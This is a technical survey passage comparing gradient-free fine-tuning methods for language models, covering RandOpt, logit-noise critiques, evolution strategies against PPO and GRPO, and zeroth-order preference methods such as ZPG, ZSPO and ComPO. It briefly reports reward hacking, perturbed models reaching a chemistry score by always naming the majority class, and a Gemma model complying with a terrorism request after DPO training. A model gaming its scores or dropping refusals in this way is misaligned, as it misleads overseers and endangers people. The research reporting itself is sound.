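Gan and Isola measured density on the Qwen2.5 family of instruction-tuned models, with σ = 0.005. On GSM8K, which consists of grade-school word problems, none of 500 noisy copies of the smallest model (0.5 billion weights) did as well as the original. For the largest model (32 billion weights), 64% of the copies matched or beat the original. On Countdown, a puzzle about writing an equation that reaches a target number, the share rose from 8% for the smallest model to 60% for the largest. Density also grew with model size at stricter margins, such as a gain of 5 points. They describe the neighbourhood of a large model as a thicket, and a search around a small or untrained model as looking for a needle in a haystack.

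The copies that gain most on one task tend to lose on others, and this becomes more pronounced as models grow. Two copies with equal scores on the tuned task can therefore differ widely on other tasks, which matters for the dispute about implicit bias.

A toy experiment by Gan and Isola suggests that thickets arise because varied pretraining data puts useful alternatives near the pretrained weights. They trained a small network to continue curves and then added noise to its weights. Without pretraining, no noisy copy continued a straight line properly. After pretraining on a mixture of waves, lines and other shapes, the copies continued the line in many different ways, some of them correct. After pretraining on lines alone, the network already solved the task, so noise didn't improve it. Gan and Isola leave open whether the same holds for language models.

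### RandOpt against PPO, GRPO and evolution strategies

Gan and Isola use this observation in a method called RandOpt. In the main experiments, RandOpt makes 5,000 noisy copies of a model, with a σ of 0.001, 0.002 or 0.003, scores each copy on 200 training problems, and keeps the best 50. For a new problem, each of the 50 copies generates an answer by always choosing the most likely next token, and RandOpt returns the most common answer.

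The researchers describe the training phase as essentially best-of-N in weight space. The copies don't depend on each other, so they can all run at once. A smaller run used 2,000 copies of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a model with openly documented training data. It took 3.2 minutes on a cluster of 200 processors and reached 70% on Countdown.

The comparison covered six models and seven tasks, with equal training compute for each method. The baselines were PPO, GRPO and evolution strategies (ES). Below are some of the results for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, as percentages of correct answers.

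| Task | Before tuning | PPO | GRPO | ES | RandOpt | ES with 50 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 10.0 | 35.3 | 32.6 | 55.6 | 58.4 | 61.9 |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 79.8 | 83.1 | 83.2 | 85.8 | 87.1 | 87.9 |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 58.6 | 64.1 | 64.6 | 61.9 | 68.7 | 67.7 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 69.5 | 76.3 | 77.0 | 77.2 | 75.9 | 76.3 |
| ROCStories (ordering sentences) | 54.7 | 49.0 | 56.3 | 64.5 | 56.5 | 55.0 |
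| USPTO (chemical reactions) | 38.5 | 44.7 | 49.7 | 52.9 | 42.3 | 39.8 |

RandOpt beats both policy gradient methods on the mathematical tasks but trails them on chemistry. It trails by wider margins in some other comparisons. For example, on MBPP with the base version of OLMo-3-7B, which had no instruction tuning, RandOpt scored 40.5% and GRPO scored 58.5%.

Gan and Isola conclude from results like these that after strong pretraining "it doesn't matter much which method you use". They think RandOpt's success shows that the hard part is over once pretraining has produced good representations, and they don't present the method as a better way to train models. They add that it fails without pretraining, doesn't improve a GPT-2 model with 0.1 billion weights, and that its gains seem to level off as the number of guesses grows, so skills far beyond the base model may still require a structured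 search.

The comparison in the table favors RandOpt by giving it 50 answers per problem and PPO and GRPO one each. When Gan and Isola used a vote over 50 samples for every method on Countdown with OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, PPO, GRPO and ES all rose to about 79%, from about 70% with a single answer, while RandOpt scored 85%. Gan and Isola acknowledge that the usual comparison disadvantages the baselines, and that RandOpt does substantially worse with only its single best copy than with 50.

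Some of the gradient baselines may also have been weak. On Countdown with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, PPO and GRPO both finished at about 10%, slightly below the untuned model, while ES reached 60% and RandOpt 64%. When a policy gradient run learns nothing on a task that other methods can learn, its settings may be more to blame than the use of gradients. Here the gradient methods miss the equal-reward standard set out earlier.

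Part of the noisy copies' improvement comes from formatting answers correctly. Gan and Isola measured this on GSM8K with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct under a strict marking scheme, where RandOpt reached 86.7%. Of that score, 19.0 points came from problems that the untuned model had solved but presented in the wrong format, and 12.3 came from newly solved problems. Format also accounted for a large part of GRPO's gain. Many random changes to a model can alter where it writes its final answer, so any optimizer can easily improve formatting. Such gains are therefore poor evidence about which optimizer to use for harder targets.

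### The same gains from a frozen model

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains with the original code but disputed the explanation that useful experts lie nearby in weight space. If that explanation were right, the method should depend on searching that space, so they removed the search step by step to see when the gains would vanish.

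On Countdown, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct scored 66.6% without added noise and 90.8% with noise in all its weights. Adding noise to a single decoder block (one of the network's layers) recovered much of the improvement, no matter which block it was. Within the first block, adding noise to any single component recovered at least 85% of the improvement.

Dufour and colleagues then left the weights unchanged and added noise to the logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities for the next token. Each candidate has its own list of random numbers, one per token in the vocabulary, which is added to the logits at every step and on every problem. At the noise scale used for OLMo, a token whose number is 1 becomes about 7.4 times as likely as before, relative to a token whose number is 0. Each candidate is in effect the original model with a fixed, random bias toward some tokens over others.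 Selection and voting work as in RandOpt, and they call the procedure logit perturb-select-vote.

On MATH-500, logit noise raised OLMo-3-7B-Instruct's score from 63.3% to 81.3% with 1,000 candidates. Weight noise reached 74.7% with 1,000 and 80.7% with 5,000. These runs allowed longer answers than Gan and Isola did. Under Gan and Isola's settings, with 5,000 candidates for each method, logit noise raised the score from 51.0% to 72.7%, and weight noise raised it to 70.0%. Across 28 combinations of model and task in those settings, logit noise was significantly better in three, significantly worse in three, and statistically indistinguishable from weight noise in the other 22.

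Plain voting explains much of the gain. Dufour and colleagues drew 50 samples from the unmodified model and took the most common answer, with no selection. This scored 77.7% on MATH-500 in their main setting, a gain of 14.4 points, compared with 18.0 for logit noise. For OLMo-3-7B-Instruct on Countdown, Gan and Isola report 66.8% for plain voting, but Dufour and colleagues report 92.0% under what they describe as the original protocol. Different sampling settings could explain the gap, because the benefit of voting depends on how varied the samples are. If the higher figure is right, the main evidence that selected copies beat plain voting no longer holds for this model.

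Selection still helps weaker models. On Countdown with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, plain voting reached 24.9%, weight noise 33.2% and logit noise 40.4%. Selection works because a candidate's noise stays the same from one problem to the next, so its score on the 200 training problems can predict its score on others. Ordinary sampling draws new randomness every time, so there is no fixed candidate to select. Best-of-N gets around this by scoring the responses to each new prompt, which requires a reward model whenever the system is used.

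Dufour and colleagues found little sign that selection finds markedly better models on Countdown with OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, although Gan and Isola's account suggests it does. The best noisy copy improved by 11 points on the problems used to select it but by only 2.4 on new ones, and the selected copies they tested were barely better than random ones (69.7% against 69.4%). Averaging the weights of the selected copies into one model gave 68.4%, far below the 90.8% or more from combining their votes. PPO is meant to find a single better policy, but for this model RandOpt improves accuracy mostly by combining votes from copies that make different mistakes.

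Other results are more favorable to the original account. Gan and Isola report a substantial gain from the single best copy of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. They also trained that model to imitate the 50 selected copies, which raised its GSM8K score from 58.8% to 74.9%, close to the committee's 76.4%. But the imitation step used gradient descent, so it doesn't show that guessing alone can produce a single good model.

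Dufour and colleagues explain the similarity between the two kinds of noise with a linear approximation. A small change to the weights shifts the logits, and at the noise scale they used, the approximate shifts predicted 89.7% of the cases in which weight noise changed the model's preferred next token. This is consistent with their explanation but doesn't establish it, because any small change to the weights, including a gradient step, acts through the logits in the same way. Unlike the random list, which shifts the same tokens in every context, a gradient step shifts particular logits in particular contexts. They claim that these gains don't require useful structure near the pretrained weights, but say that such structure may still exist, particularly in models larger than the 7 billion weights they tested.

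### Accuracy in place of human preference

Neither study of random perturbations used human preferences or a preference model. A program could check the answers to every task, including ROCStories, which Gan and Isola list as creative writing but which asks the model to put five sentences in order. Both papers report accuracy but not KL divergence from the starting model, so their results can't be placed on the curve of reward against drift.

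Higher accuracy can also hide poor behaviour. The USPTO task asks a model to sort chemical reactions into ten classes, and one class makes up 31.9% of the test set. In Dufour and colleagues' runs under the original settings, weight noise and logit noise both brought all three Qwen models to exactly 31.9%, the score a model would get by always naming that class. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct had started at 6.3%, so by solution density its neighbourhood would appear to be full of models that are good at classifying reactions.

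Moving these methods to RLHF would also mean replacing the vote. Fifty solutions to an equation often reach the same number, but 50 drafts of a student's apology to a professor will all differ, so there is no most common one to return. A reward model could choose among the drafts, which is best-of-N with a noisier source of candidates. Alternatively, one could keep only the copy with the highest average reward, but that would lose the committee, which supplied most of the gain for the strongest models. Neither study measured whether people preferred the resulting answers, as Nakano and colleagues did for best-of-64, and a copy that solves more arithmetic puzzles may not write a better apology.

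## Updating weights from scores alone

RandOpt keeps 50 of its 5,000 noisy copies and never changes the original model. An evolution strategy (ES) uses the scores of all its copies, including the bad ones, to update the original weights, then makes new noisy copies of the updated model. After a few hundred rounds, ES produces one trained model, as PPO and GRPO do, so it is the closest gradient-free substitute for the policy gradient step.

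Engineers have used evolution strategies since the 1970s. In 2017, Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI showed that they could train neural networks for games and control problems about as well as reinforcement learning. Later work used networks with at most a few million weights and typically needed 10,000 or more copies of the network per step, so most researchers expected the method to fail on language models. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2026) used it to update every weight in language models with billions of weights, with only 30 copies per step.

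### One step of the algorithm

Let θ be the current weights. The algorithm draws 30 noise vectors, ε₁ to ε₃₀, each containing an independent standard Gaussian number for every weight. Copy n of the model has weights θ + σεₙ, with σ = 0.001 in the Countdown experiments. Each copy answers the same 200 training problems by greedy decoding (always taking the most likely next token), and Rₙ is copy n's average reward.

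The algorithm then converts the 30 rewards to z-scores by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, as GRPO does within each group of responses. Finally, it adds up the noise vectors, weighted by these scores Zₙ:

θ ← θ + α × (1/30) × Σ Zₙ εₙ, with α = 0.0005.

Suppose there are only three copies, which solve 10%, 12% and 14% of the problems. Their z-scores are −1.22, 0 and 1.22. If one weight received noise of 0.5, −1 and 1.5 in these copies, the average of that noise, weighted by z-score, is (−0.61 + 0 + 1.84)/3 = 0.41, and the weight rises by 0.0002. It rises because its noise was higher in the best copy than in the worst. The same calculation runs for every other weight, and then the next round begins.

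Qiu and colleagues deliberately left out refinements that Salimans and colleagues explored, such as replacing rewards with their ranks or pairing each noise vector with its negative. They also used the same settings for every model on Countdown.

### Why the average update follows a gradient

The update contains no derivative, but on average it points along one. Let R(θ) be the average reward of a model with weights θ, and let J(θ) be the average of R(θ + σε) over all possible noise. J is a smoothed version of R. Write x for the noisy weights θ + σε and p(x) for their Gaussian density, which is centred on θ. Then

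J(θ) = ∫ R(x) p(x) dx

∇J(θ) = ∫ R(x) p(x) (x − θ)/σ² dx = (1/σ) × the average of R(θ + σε) ε.

The second line uses ∇p = p ∇log p, the same identity that the policy gradient applies to a distribution over responses. ES applies it to a distribution over weights, so averaging reward times noise over the copies gives an unbiased estimate of σ∇J.

Converting rewards to z-scores changes little. Subtracting the mean acts as a baseline, and dividing by the standard deviation mainly changes the step length. For rewards that are linear or quadratic in the weights, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) show in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* that the average update is the gradient of the reward multiplied by ασ/σ_R, where σ_R is the standard deviation of the copies' rewards.

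Smoothing matters because the reward itself has no useful slope. With greedy decoding, a tiny change to a weight usually leaves every answer the same, until at some point an answer flips from wrong to right. A simple example is a reward that is 1 if a single weight θ is above zero and 0 otherwise. At θ = −0.001 the ordinary derivative is zero, but with σ = 0.001, 16% of the noisy copies land above zero. Raising θ by 0.0001 would increase that share to 18%, so the smoothed reward has a slope that ES can follow. At θ = −0.005, fewer than one copy in three million would land above zero, so all 30 copies would almost certainly score zero and give no direction.

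ES is "gradient-free" only in the sense that it doesn't use backpropagation. It still follows a gradient, which it estimates from scores. If ES trains a model as well as GRPO does, RLHF can do without backpropagation in its last step, but it may still need to find a direction that improves the score. Best-of-N and RandOpt are better evidence on whether it needs one, since neither computes a direction.

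### Noise in weights and noise in tokens

Every optimizer that learns from scores has to try different things and compare the results. GRPO varies its outputs by sampling each token at random. ES randomizes each copy of the model once, before it writes anything, and the copy then answers all 200 problems deterministically.

This makes the noise in a policy gradient estimate depend on the length of the response. To estimate the gradient from a 1,000-token response, a policy gradient adds up 1,000 terms, one per token, and multiplies them all by the same reward, even though most of those tokens had little to do with whether the answer was right. The terms are uncorrelated, so the variance of their sum grows roughly in proportion to the response's length. ES compares whole models instead of summing over tokens, so a long response adds no more randomness than a short one.

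Qiu and colleagues think this makes ES more consistent from one run to the next. Results from Hoy and colleagues are consistent with that view. After training on Countdown, their ES models scored 74.5% with a standard deviation of 0.7 points, and their GRPO models scored 69.2% with a standard deviation of 4.9. However, they ran each method with only three seeds, and a smaller learning rate might have made GRPO's results vary less.

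The choice of noise also changes the objective. GRPO maximizes the average reward of responses sampled from one model. ES, as Qiu and colleagues run it, maximizes the average reward of greedy answers from randomly perturbed copies of the model. Hoy and colleagues also test their models with greedy decoding, which may give ES a small advantage because ES scores its copies that way during training, while GRPO samples its responses. Replacing GRPO with ES in these experiments therefore changes a little more than the optimizer.

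But a model has far more weights than an answer has tokens. In a 2019 theoretical analysis, Vemula and colleagues found that the number of samples needed to explore with noise in the weights grows with the square of the number of weights. With noise in the actions, the number of samples needed doesn't depend on the number of weights, but it grows with the fourth power of the task's length. This analysis implies that long answers favour ES, but that having billions of weights ought to rule it out.

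### How 30 copies can steer billions of weights

Thirty noise vectors span at most 30 directions in a space with billions, so nearly all of each update is random. Hoy and colleagues calculate how much of an update follows the gradient when the reward is linear. For 30 copies of a model with 4 billion weights, at most about 8 billionths of the update's squared length lies along the gradient.

That share is a misleading guide to progress because the steps add up differently in different directions. Hoy and colleagues' formulas give an average movement along the gradient of √s per step, in units of α, where s is the fraction of the variance in the copies' rewards that the slope explains. In the same units, the random movement in any single direction has a standard deviation of about 1/√30, or 0.18.

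Suppose the slope explains only 1% of the variance. The average movement along the gradient is then 0.1 per step, which is smaller than the noise. Over 100 steps, the average movements add up to 10, while the random ones largely cancel and reach only about 1.8, so the model makes steady progress along the gradient. This calculation does not depend on the number of weights.

The number of weights matters only if the random movement in all the other directions does harm. In a direction where the reward curves downward with curvature λ, a random displacement x lowers the reward by ½λx². The expected drop from one step's random movement is therefore ½(α²/30) times the sum of the curvatures over all directions. If 1,000 directions are curved and 4 billion are flat, only the 1,000 contribute to the sum. If all 4 billion were equally curved, the drop would be 4 million times larger, and ES would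 damage the model faster than it could improve it. Curvature also adds to the differences between the copies' rewards, which makes the slope harder to detect.

So 30 copies can be enough if the reward is nearly flat in most directions, meaning its effective dimension is low. MeZO, a method Malladi and colleagues published in 2023, was an early sign that this might work for language models. It builds on simultaneous perturbation, a technique from 1992 that moves all the weights along one random direction, measures the result on both sides of the starting point, and uses the difference to estimate the slope along that direction. Qiu and colleagues note that MeZO greatly reduced the memory needed for fine-tuning but performed no better than other methods.

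Liang and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence. They found, according to Hoy and colleagues, that fine-tuning landscapes have curvature in only a few dimensions. In their own ES runs, Hoy and colleagues found that the weights move almost exactly as the theory predicts for a flat landscape. But a direction that is flat for the training task may not be flat for the model's other abilities, which is why the same studies also examine drift and forgetting.

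Pretraining probably explains much of the difference from earlier work, in which far smaller networks needed thousands of copies. The thickets that Gan and Isola found around large pretrained models support this explanation. Qiu and colleagues treat the question as open. They suggest a link to earlier findings that fine-tuning a language model requires changes in relatively few dimensions, and their conference poster lists as a future topic the idea that models with more weights are easier to optimize.

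### Memory, and cheaper noise

Backpropagation requires much more memory than running a model. A model with 7 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 14 gigabytes, and its gradients take up another 14. The Adam optimizer keeps two running averages for every weight, which at four bytes each add 56 gigabytes. Storing the network's intermediate results takes additional memory.

ES needs little more memory than the 14 gigabytes for the weights. It stores the random seed that generated the noise rather than the noise itself. To test a copy, the program regenerates the noise one layer at a time, adds it to the weights, scores the model and then subtracts the same noise. Machines working together need to exchange only seeds and scores, whereas machines that train by gradient descent must share gradients for billions of weights. Qiu and colleagues plan to extend ES to quantized models,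 whose weights can take only a few discrete values and so have no ordinary derivatives.

Running the copies is less efficient than you would expect from the memory figures. Graphics processors work fastest when many prompts pass through the same weights at once, but every ES copy has different weights. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar et al., 2025) addresses this with EGGROLL, a method that uses low-rank noise. Hoy and colleagues credit such low-rank methods with making ES more efficient and easier to scale.

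The saving is easiest to see for one weight matrix W with 2,560 rows and columns. Ordinary noise for this matrix consists of 6.6 million random numbers. Rank-one noise consists of two random vectors, a and b, with 5,120 numbers in total, and the noise at row i and column j is aᵢbⱼ. When an input x passes through a noisy copy, the output is

Wx + σ a (b · x).

Computing Wx takes most of the work, but it uses the same matrix for every copy, so the processor can handle all the copies' inputs together and then add a correction for each one that takes little compute. A weighted sum of 30 such noise matrices can have rank 30, so the update is less restricted than any single copy's noise. This noise is not Gaussian, and the smoothing identity no longer holds exactly. But the entries are still uncorrelated and have the same variance, so for small σ the average update still follows the gradient.

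### Who wins on Countdown

Qiu and colleagues compared ES with PPO and several versions of GRPO on Countdown. Every method trained on 200 problems and could score up to about 3 million responses per run. The table gives the percentage of 2,000 test problems that each model solved. The first GRPO column comes from a small open-source program, GRPO-Zero, and the second from VERL, a widely used reinforcement learning library. Dr. GRPO is a variant that, among other changes, doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards.

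| Model | Before tuning | PPO | GRPO (GRPO-Zero) | GRPO (VERL) | Dr. GRPO (VERL) | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 13.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.7 | 14.2 | 14.8 | 27.8 | 31.0 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10.0 | 20.1 | 32.5 | 37.8 | 43.8 | 60.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.2 | 55.1 | 52.8 | 57.0 | 57.5 | 66.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.4 | 11.2 | 13.0 | 14.9 | 13.9 | 16.8 |
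| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.2 | 35.3 | 38.8 | 42.5 | 47.8 | 51.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 46.9 | 50.2 | 61.2 |

ES scores highest in every row, but the size of its lead depends on the version of GRPO. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, ES scored 37.3%, more than twice GRPO-Zero's 14.8% but only 6 points above Dr. GRPO. For the smallest Qwen model, GRPO appeared unable to learn the task in one version but came within 2 points of ES in the other. The table also supports the suspicion that Gan and Isola's gradient baselines were weak, since PPO and GRPO bring Llama-3.1-8B to between 43% and 51% here, compared with about 10% in their results.

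Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, repeated the experiment on the two models below and got a different ranking. They used Qiu and colleagues' ES code with the same σ, α and number of copies, and trained GRPO with VERL. Qiu and colleagues' GRPO figures are ranges across all their versions, including Dr. GRPO.

| Model | ES, Qiu and colleagues | ES, Abdi and colleagues | GRPO, Qiu and colleagues | GRPO, Abdi and colleagues |
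|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 37.3 | 53.0 | 13.9–31.0 | 56.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.8 | 15.2 | 13.0–14.9 | 37.6 |

The Llama row is more informative. The two groups' ES results are within 2 points of each other, so the task and scoring are probably similar enough to compare. Their GRPO results differ by more than 20 points, which suggests that Qiu and colleagues' GRPO baseline was too weak for this model.

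Differences in sampling, batch size and tuning may contribute to this gap. Abdi and colleagues sampled 30 responses per problem, compared with 8 in Qiu and colleagues' VERL runs, and used smaller batches. Qiu and colleagues tuned PPO and GRPO-Zero separately for each model, trying four combinations of learning rate and KL penalty, but ran VERL with its standard settings for mathematics. The library can't explain the gap, since both groups used VERL. A larger budget is also an unlikely explanation, because Abdi and colleagues' runs could sample at most about 3 million responses too.

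Both methods did much better with Qwen in the second study. Abdi and colleagues changed the ES code to put the problems into Qwen's chat template, which improved the model's accuracy on Countdown, and to store numbers in a more precise 16-bit format, which helped on some tasks.

Rounding may be why the precision mattered. A typical ES step changes each weight by about 0.00009. In the less precise format, the values available near 0.05 are 0.00024 apart, so rounding can erase a change that small. In the other format, they are 0.00003 apart. Whatever the reason, the same algorithm with the same settings gained 16 points from such details, far more than the gap between ES and the best GRPO result in either study of this model.

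The two studies also measure accuracy differently. Qiu and colleagues report accuracy on test problems at the end of training, while Abdi and colleagues report the highest validation accuracy during training. The second measure somewhat overstates the accuracy of both methods, especially the one whose accuracy fluctuates more.

### Results on other tasks

Abdi and colleagues found much smaller differences on three mathematics benchmarks. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, ES scored 77.4% to GRPO's 80.4% on GSM8K, 59.1% to 63.2% on MATH, and 15.2% to 18.2% on the harder OlympiadBench. With Llama-3.2-1B, ES was slightly ahead on GSM8K and slightly behind on the other two. They conclude that ES comes within 3 or 4 points of GRPO, which fits all their results except Llama's on Countdown.

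Hoy and colleagues compared the methods on a newer model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, and included two tasks outside mathematics, one made up of chemistry questions and the other, BoolQ, of yes-or-no questions about a passage of text. They tried three noise levels for ES and four learning rates for GRPO, and used no KL penalty with either method. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when they trained the model on one task at a time.

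| Task | Before tuning | GRPO | ES, 100 steps | ES, 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 20.5 | 74.5 | 75.1 | 78.6 |
| MATH | 61.8 | 68.8 | 72.4 | 74.0 |
| Chemistry | 63.4 | 74.9 | 68.1 | 76.5 |
| BoolQ | 83.7 | 86.6 | 87.2 | 88.1 |

ES did best on every task with 300 steps, but with 100 steps it was ahead on three and clearly behind on chemistry. Most of these margins are too small to rank the methods. In separate runs with three seeds, even the untrained model's average mathematics score differed, at 61.4% in the ES runs and 66.2% in the GRPO runs. A second model, Llama-3.2-3B, reached 37.4% on Countdown with ES and 37.8% with GRPO, in one run each.

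In the February 2026 revision of their paper, Qiu and colleagues added a comparison with stronger baselines. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with ES on problems from MATH and compared it with three publicly released models that other groups had trained with PPO, GRPO and Dr. GRPO. On MATH-500, the model scored 53.0% before ES training, three ES checkpoints scored between 76.6% and 80.6%, and the three reinforcement learning models scored between 78.0% and 80.6%.

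Here Qiu and colleagues claim only that ES is competitive. The baselines are more credible than those on Countdown because their developers had tuned them for mathematics. But at least one of them, the PPO model, was trained on different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the optimizer.

ES also raised Qwen2.5-3B from 2.5% to 69.5% on Sudoku and Qwen2.5-14B from 0.2% to 29.5% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples. Qiu and colleagues give no reinforcement learning results for either task. The gains show that ES can train a model that almost always fails at first, even though the scores of 30 copies provide little information when nearly all of them are zero.

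The results suggest that ES can reach about the same accuracy as a well-tuned policy gradient when a program checks the answers. ES therefore meets the equal-reward standard set out earlier for most of these tasks, with Llama-3.2-1B on Countdown the clearest exception. No study here found a task where a carefully tuned GRPO failed and ES succeeded.

### What equal accuracy costs

ES can reach the same accuracy as GRPO but require scoring many more responses. For each task, Hoy and colleagues scored about 40,000 responses with GRPO, 600,000 (about 15 times as many) with 100 steps of ES, and 1.8 million (about 45 times as many) with 300 steps.

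The difference in compute is smaller, because ES only runs the model forward. Hoy and colleagues estimate that a GRPO response takes as much compute as four ES responses, because it needs a forward pass through the policy, another through the reference model, and a backward pass equivalent to two forward passes. On this basis, ES used 3.7 times as much compute as GRPO with 100 steps and 11 times as much with 300. The difference in running time may be larger, since generating text one token at a time makes poor use of the hardware and ES generates far more text.

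Hoy and colleagues report that both methods had stopped improving by the end of training, so GRPO needed fewer responses because it learned faster, not because its training was cut short. But the compute ES needs depends heavily on the set-up. Abdi and colleagues gave GRPO 30 responses per problem, the same as the number of copies in ES, and found that the two methods peaked after a similar number of steps on every task except Countdown. By the four-to-one count, ES would have used less compute than GRPO on those tasks.

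The first version of *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, from 2025, listed sample efficiency among the advantages of ES over reinforcement learning. The abstract of the ICML 2026 version omits it but still lists better tolerance of delayed rewards, more consistent results across base models, less reward hacking and more stable training. The claim about reward hacking is based on a separate experiment in which Qiu and colleagues rewarded a model for short answers.

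## Training on human preferences without policy gradients

Evolution strategies (ES) need a score for every noisy copy of a model, and in the experiments so far a program supplied it by checking answers. A reward model could replace the program without changing the algorithm, because ES uses only the score. Some researchers drop the reward model and base each update directly on a comparison between two versions of the policy. Others keep learned scores but search over small sets of added weights.

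### What a single comparison reveals

Suppose f(θ) measures how good a model with weights θ is. Nobody can observe f, but someone can say whether a slightly altered model is better. If the alteration is a small step of size r in a random direction z, then

f(θ + rz) − f(θ) ≈ r (z · ∇f(θ)).

The answer "better" or "worse" therefore gives the sign of z · ∇f(θ), the slope along z. For instance, if the gradient is (3, 4), the slope along (1, −1) is −1. The answer is "worse", so the update moves toward (−1, 1), which correctly raises the second weight but wrongly lowers the first.

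Such mistakes cancel over many comparisons. The method multiplies each z by +1 if the altered model was better and by −1 if it was worse, then averages the results. Each z has one component along the gradient and another perpendicular to it. After the multiplication, the first always points uphill, while the second is as likely to point one way as the opposite way and averages to zero. The average therefore points along the gradient, although its length doesn't show how steep the slope is. Such methods are called zeroth-order because they use a function's values, or comparisons between them, but not its derivatives.

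### People as the selection step

People steered evolutionary searches long before RLHF. In 1986 Richard Dawkins described a program that drew a branching figure and several mutated offspring, and the user picked the one to breed from. Karl Sims evolved computer images the same way in 1991. This approach, called interactive evolution, needs no model of the user's taste, but the user has to look at every candidate.

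Two later methods applied comparisons to policies without requiring a neural reward model. In 2011 Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag proposed having an expert rank a robot's attempts, and used the rankings to estimate which new policies would do well. In 2014 Busa-Fekete and colleagues used pairwise comparisons of sample runs in an evolutionary search, with a procedure for deciding how many comparisons each candidate needed.

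Ranking several candidates at once provides more information than comparing two, since a ranking of five settles ten pairwise comparisons. Tang, Rybin and Chang analysed optimisation from rankings in 2024 and used people's rankings to improve the output of an image generator. Their theory assumes a ranking oracle, which always orders the candidates correctly.

The number of responses people can judge limits all these methods. A single Countdown run by Qiu and colleagues could score up to 3 million responses, while WebGPT's reward model was trained on about 16,000 human comparisons. A reward model trained on a limited number of human judgements can score as many responses as the optimizer needs.

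### Policy gradients estimated from votes

Zhang and Ying (2024), in *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, replace the perfect ranking with votes from people, who sometimes choose the worse attempt. Their algorithm, ZPG, picks one random direction v of length 1 and moves the weights a distance μ along it. The old and new policies each attempt the task N times, and M people vote for the better attempt in each pair.

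ZPG then runs the Bradley-Terry model backwards. If 60% of voters prefer the new policy's attempt, its reward is higher by about ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. The average of these gaps over the N pairs estimates ΔV, the difference in expected reward between the policies, and the update is

θ ← θ + α (d/μ) ΔV v,

where d is the number of weights. ZPG caps the percentages, because a unanimous vote would imply an infinite gap. A variant, ZBCPG, alters only a few randomly chosen weights at a time.

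Human votes make very small perturbations impractical. If two attempts differ in reward by 0.01, about 50.25% of people prefer the better one. Even with 40,000 votes, chance moves that percentage by about 0.25 points, as much as the margin over 50%. Dividing by the perturbation size μ then magnifies the error. Zhang and Ying therefore use larger perturbations than standard zeroth-order theory recommends, even though this makes the slope estimate less accurate.

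They prove that both algorithms reach a policy where the gradient is nearly zero, which may be only a local optimum. The number of votes needed is at most proportional to

d⁸ H³ / ε⁵,

apart from a logarithmic factor, where H is the number of steps in the task and ε is the allowed squared length of the gradient. Doubling the number of weights multiplies this bound by at least 256. Real runs may need far fewer votes, but the theorem gives little reassurance about models with billions of weights.

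The experiments use a small grid of 25 squares, some of which carry rewards or penalties. An agent makes 20 moves, and 40% of its moves go in the opposite direction to the one it chose. The policy is a table of 100 weights, one for each move from each square. Before every update, 1,000 simulated evaluators vote on each of 1,000 pairs of attempts, a total of a million votes.

ZPG finished with an average return of 1.94, compared with 1.80 for PPO with a learned reward model and −4.13 for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on stored comparisons. Zhang and Ying attribute DPO's failure partly to its assumption that an action always has the same result. That assumption holds for text, because adding a particular token to a sentence always gives the same longer sentence, so this advantage over DPO would not carry over to language models.

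### Using only the majority

ZPG requires knowing how a reward gap translates into votes. *Provable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with an Unknown Link Function* (Zhang and Ying, 2025) removes this requirement with an algorithm called ZSPO, which uses only which policy wins the majority of votes. ZSPO moves the weights along v if the altered policy wins and in the opposite direction if it loses.

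A majority can favour the policy with the lower average reward, though. Suppose one policy always earns a reward of 5, while another earns 8 in 60% of its attempts and 0 otherwise, for an average of 4.8. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people comparing single attempts prefer the second policy about 57% of the time. If each person compares large batches of attempts by their average quality, a majority favours the first policy.

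ZSPO therefore lets evaluators compare batches. Larger batches reduce an error in its guarantee that more updates or more voters can't remove. But people can't reliably average many attempts, as Zhang and Ying acknowledge, so there is a limit to how small a difference between policies evaluators can detect.

The test again used a grid, with 10 moves and 100 simulated evaluators, and took two hours on one processor. It used only batches of a single attempt. ZSPO did about as well as the best competing methods when the evaluators followed the Bradley-Terry model. When they followed a different rule that none of the methods was given, ZSPO learned much faster than ZPG, although both reached a similar final return.

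### ComPO's comparisons on stored pairs

*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses comparisons to train language models with up to 9 billion weights. Its method, ComPO, first appeared at NeurIPS in 2025. ComPO needs no new votes because it evaluates each altered model on preference pairs that people or other models have already labelled.

ComPO is meant to fix a problem with DPO, which trains a policy by gradient descent without a separate reward model. DPO rearranges the exact solution of the RLHF objective into a formula for the reward in terms of the policy. It then puts this formula into the Bradley-Terry model and adjusts the policy so that the model predicts the preference labels.

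DPO only widens the gap in likelihood between the preferred and rejected responses, so it can make the preferred response less likely as long as the rejected one falls further. This is called likelihood displacement, and the lost probability can go to something worse than either response. Chen and colleagues cite a Gemma model that initially refused a request to help terrorists infiltrate a government agency but complied after DPO training.

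ComPO counts an altered model as better only if it makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely. A model that makes both less likely doesn't count as better, even if the gap between them widens. For a batch of pairs, ComPO applies this test to the average log-likelihoods.

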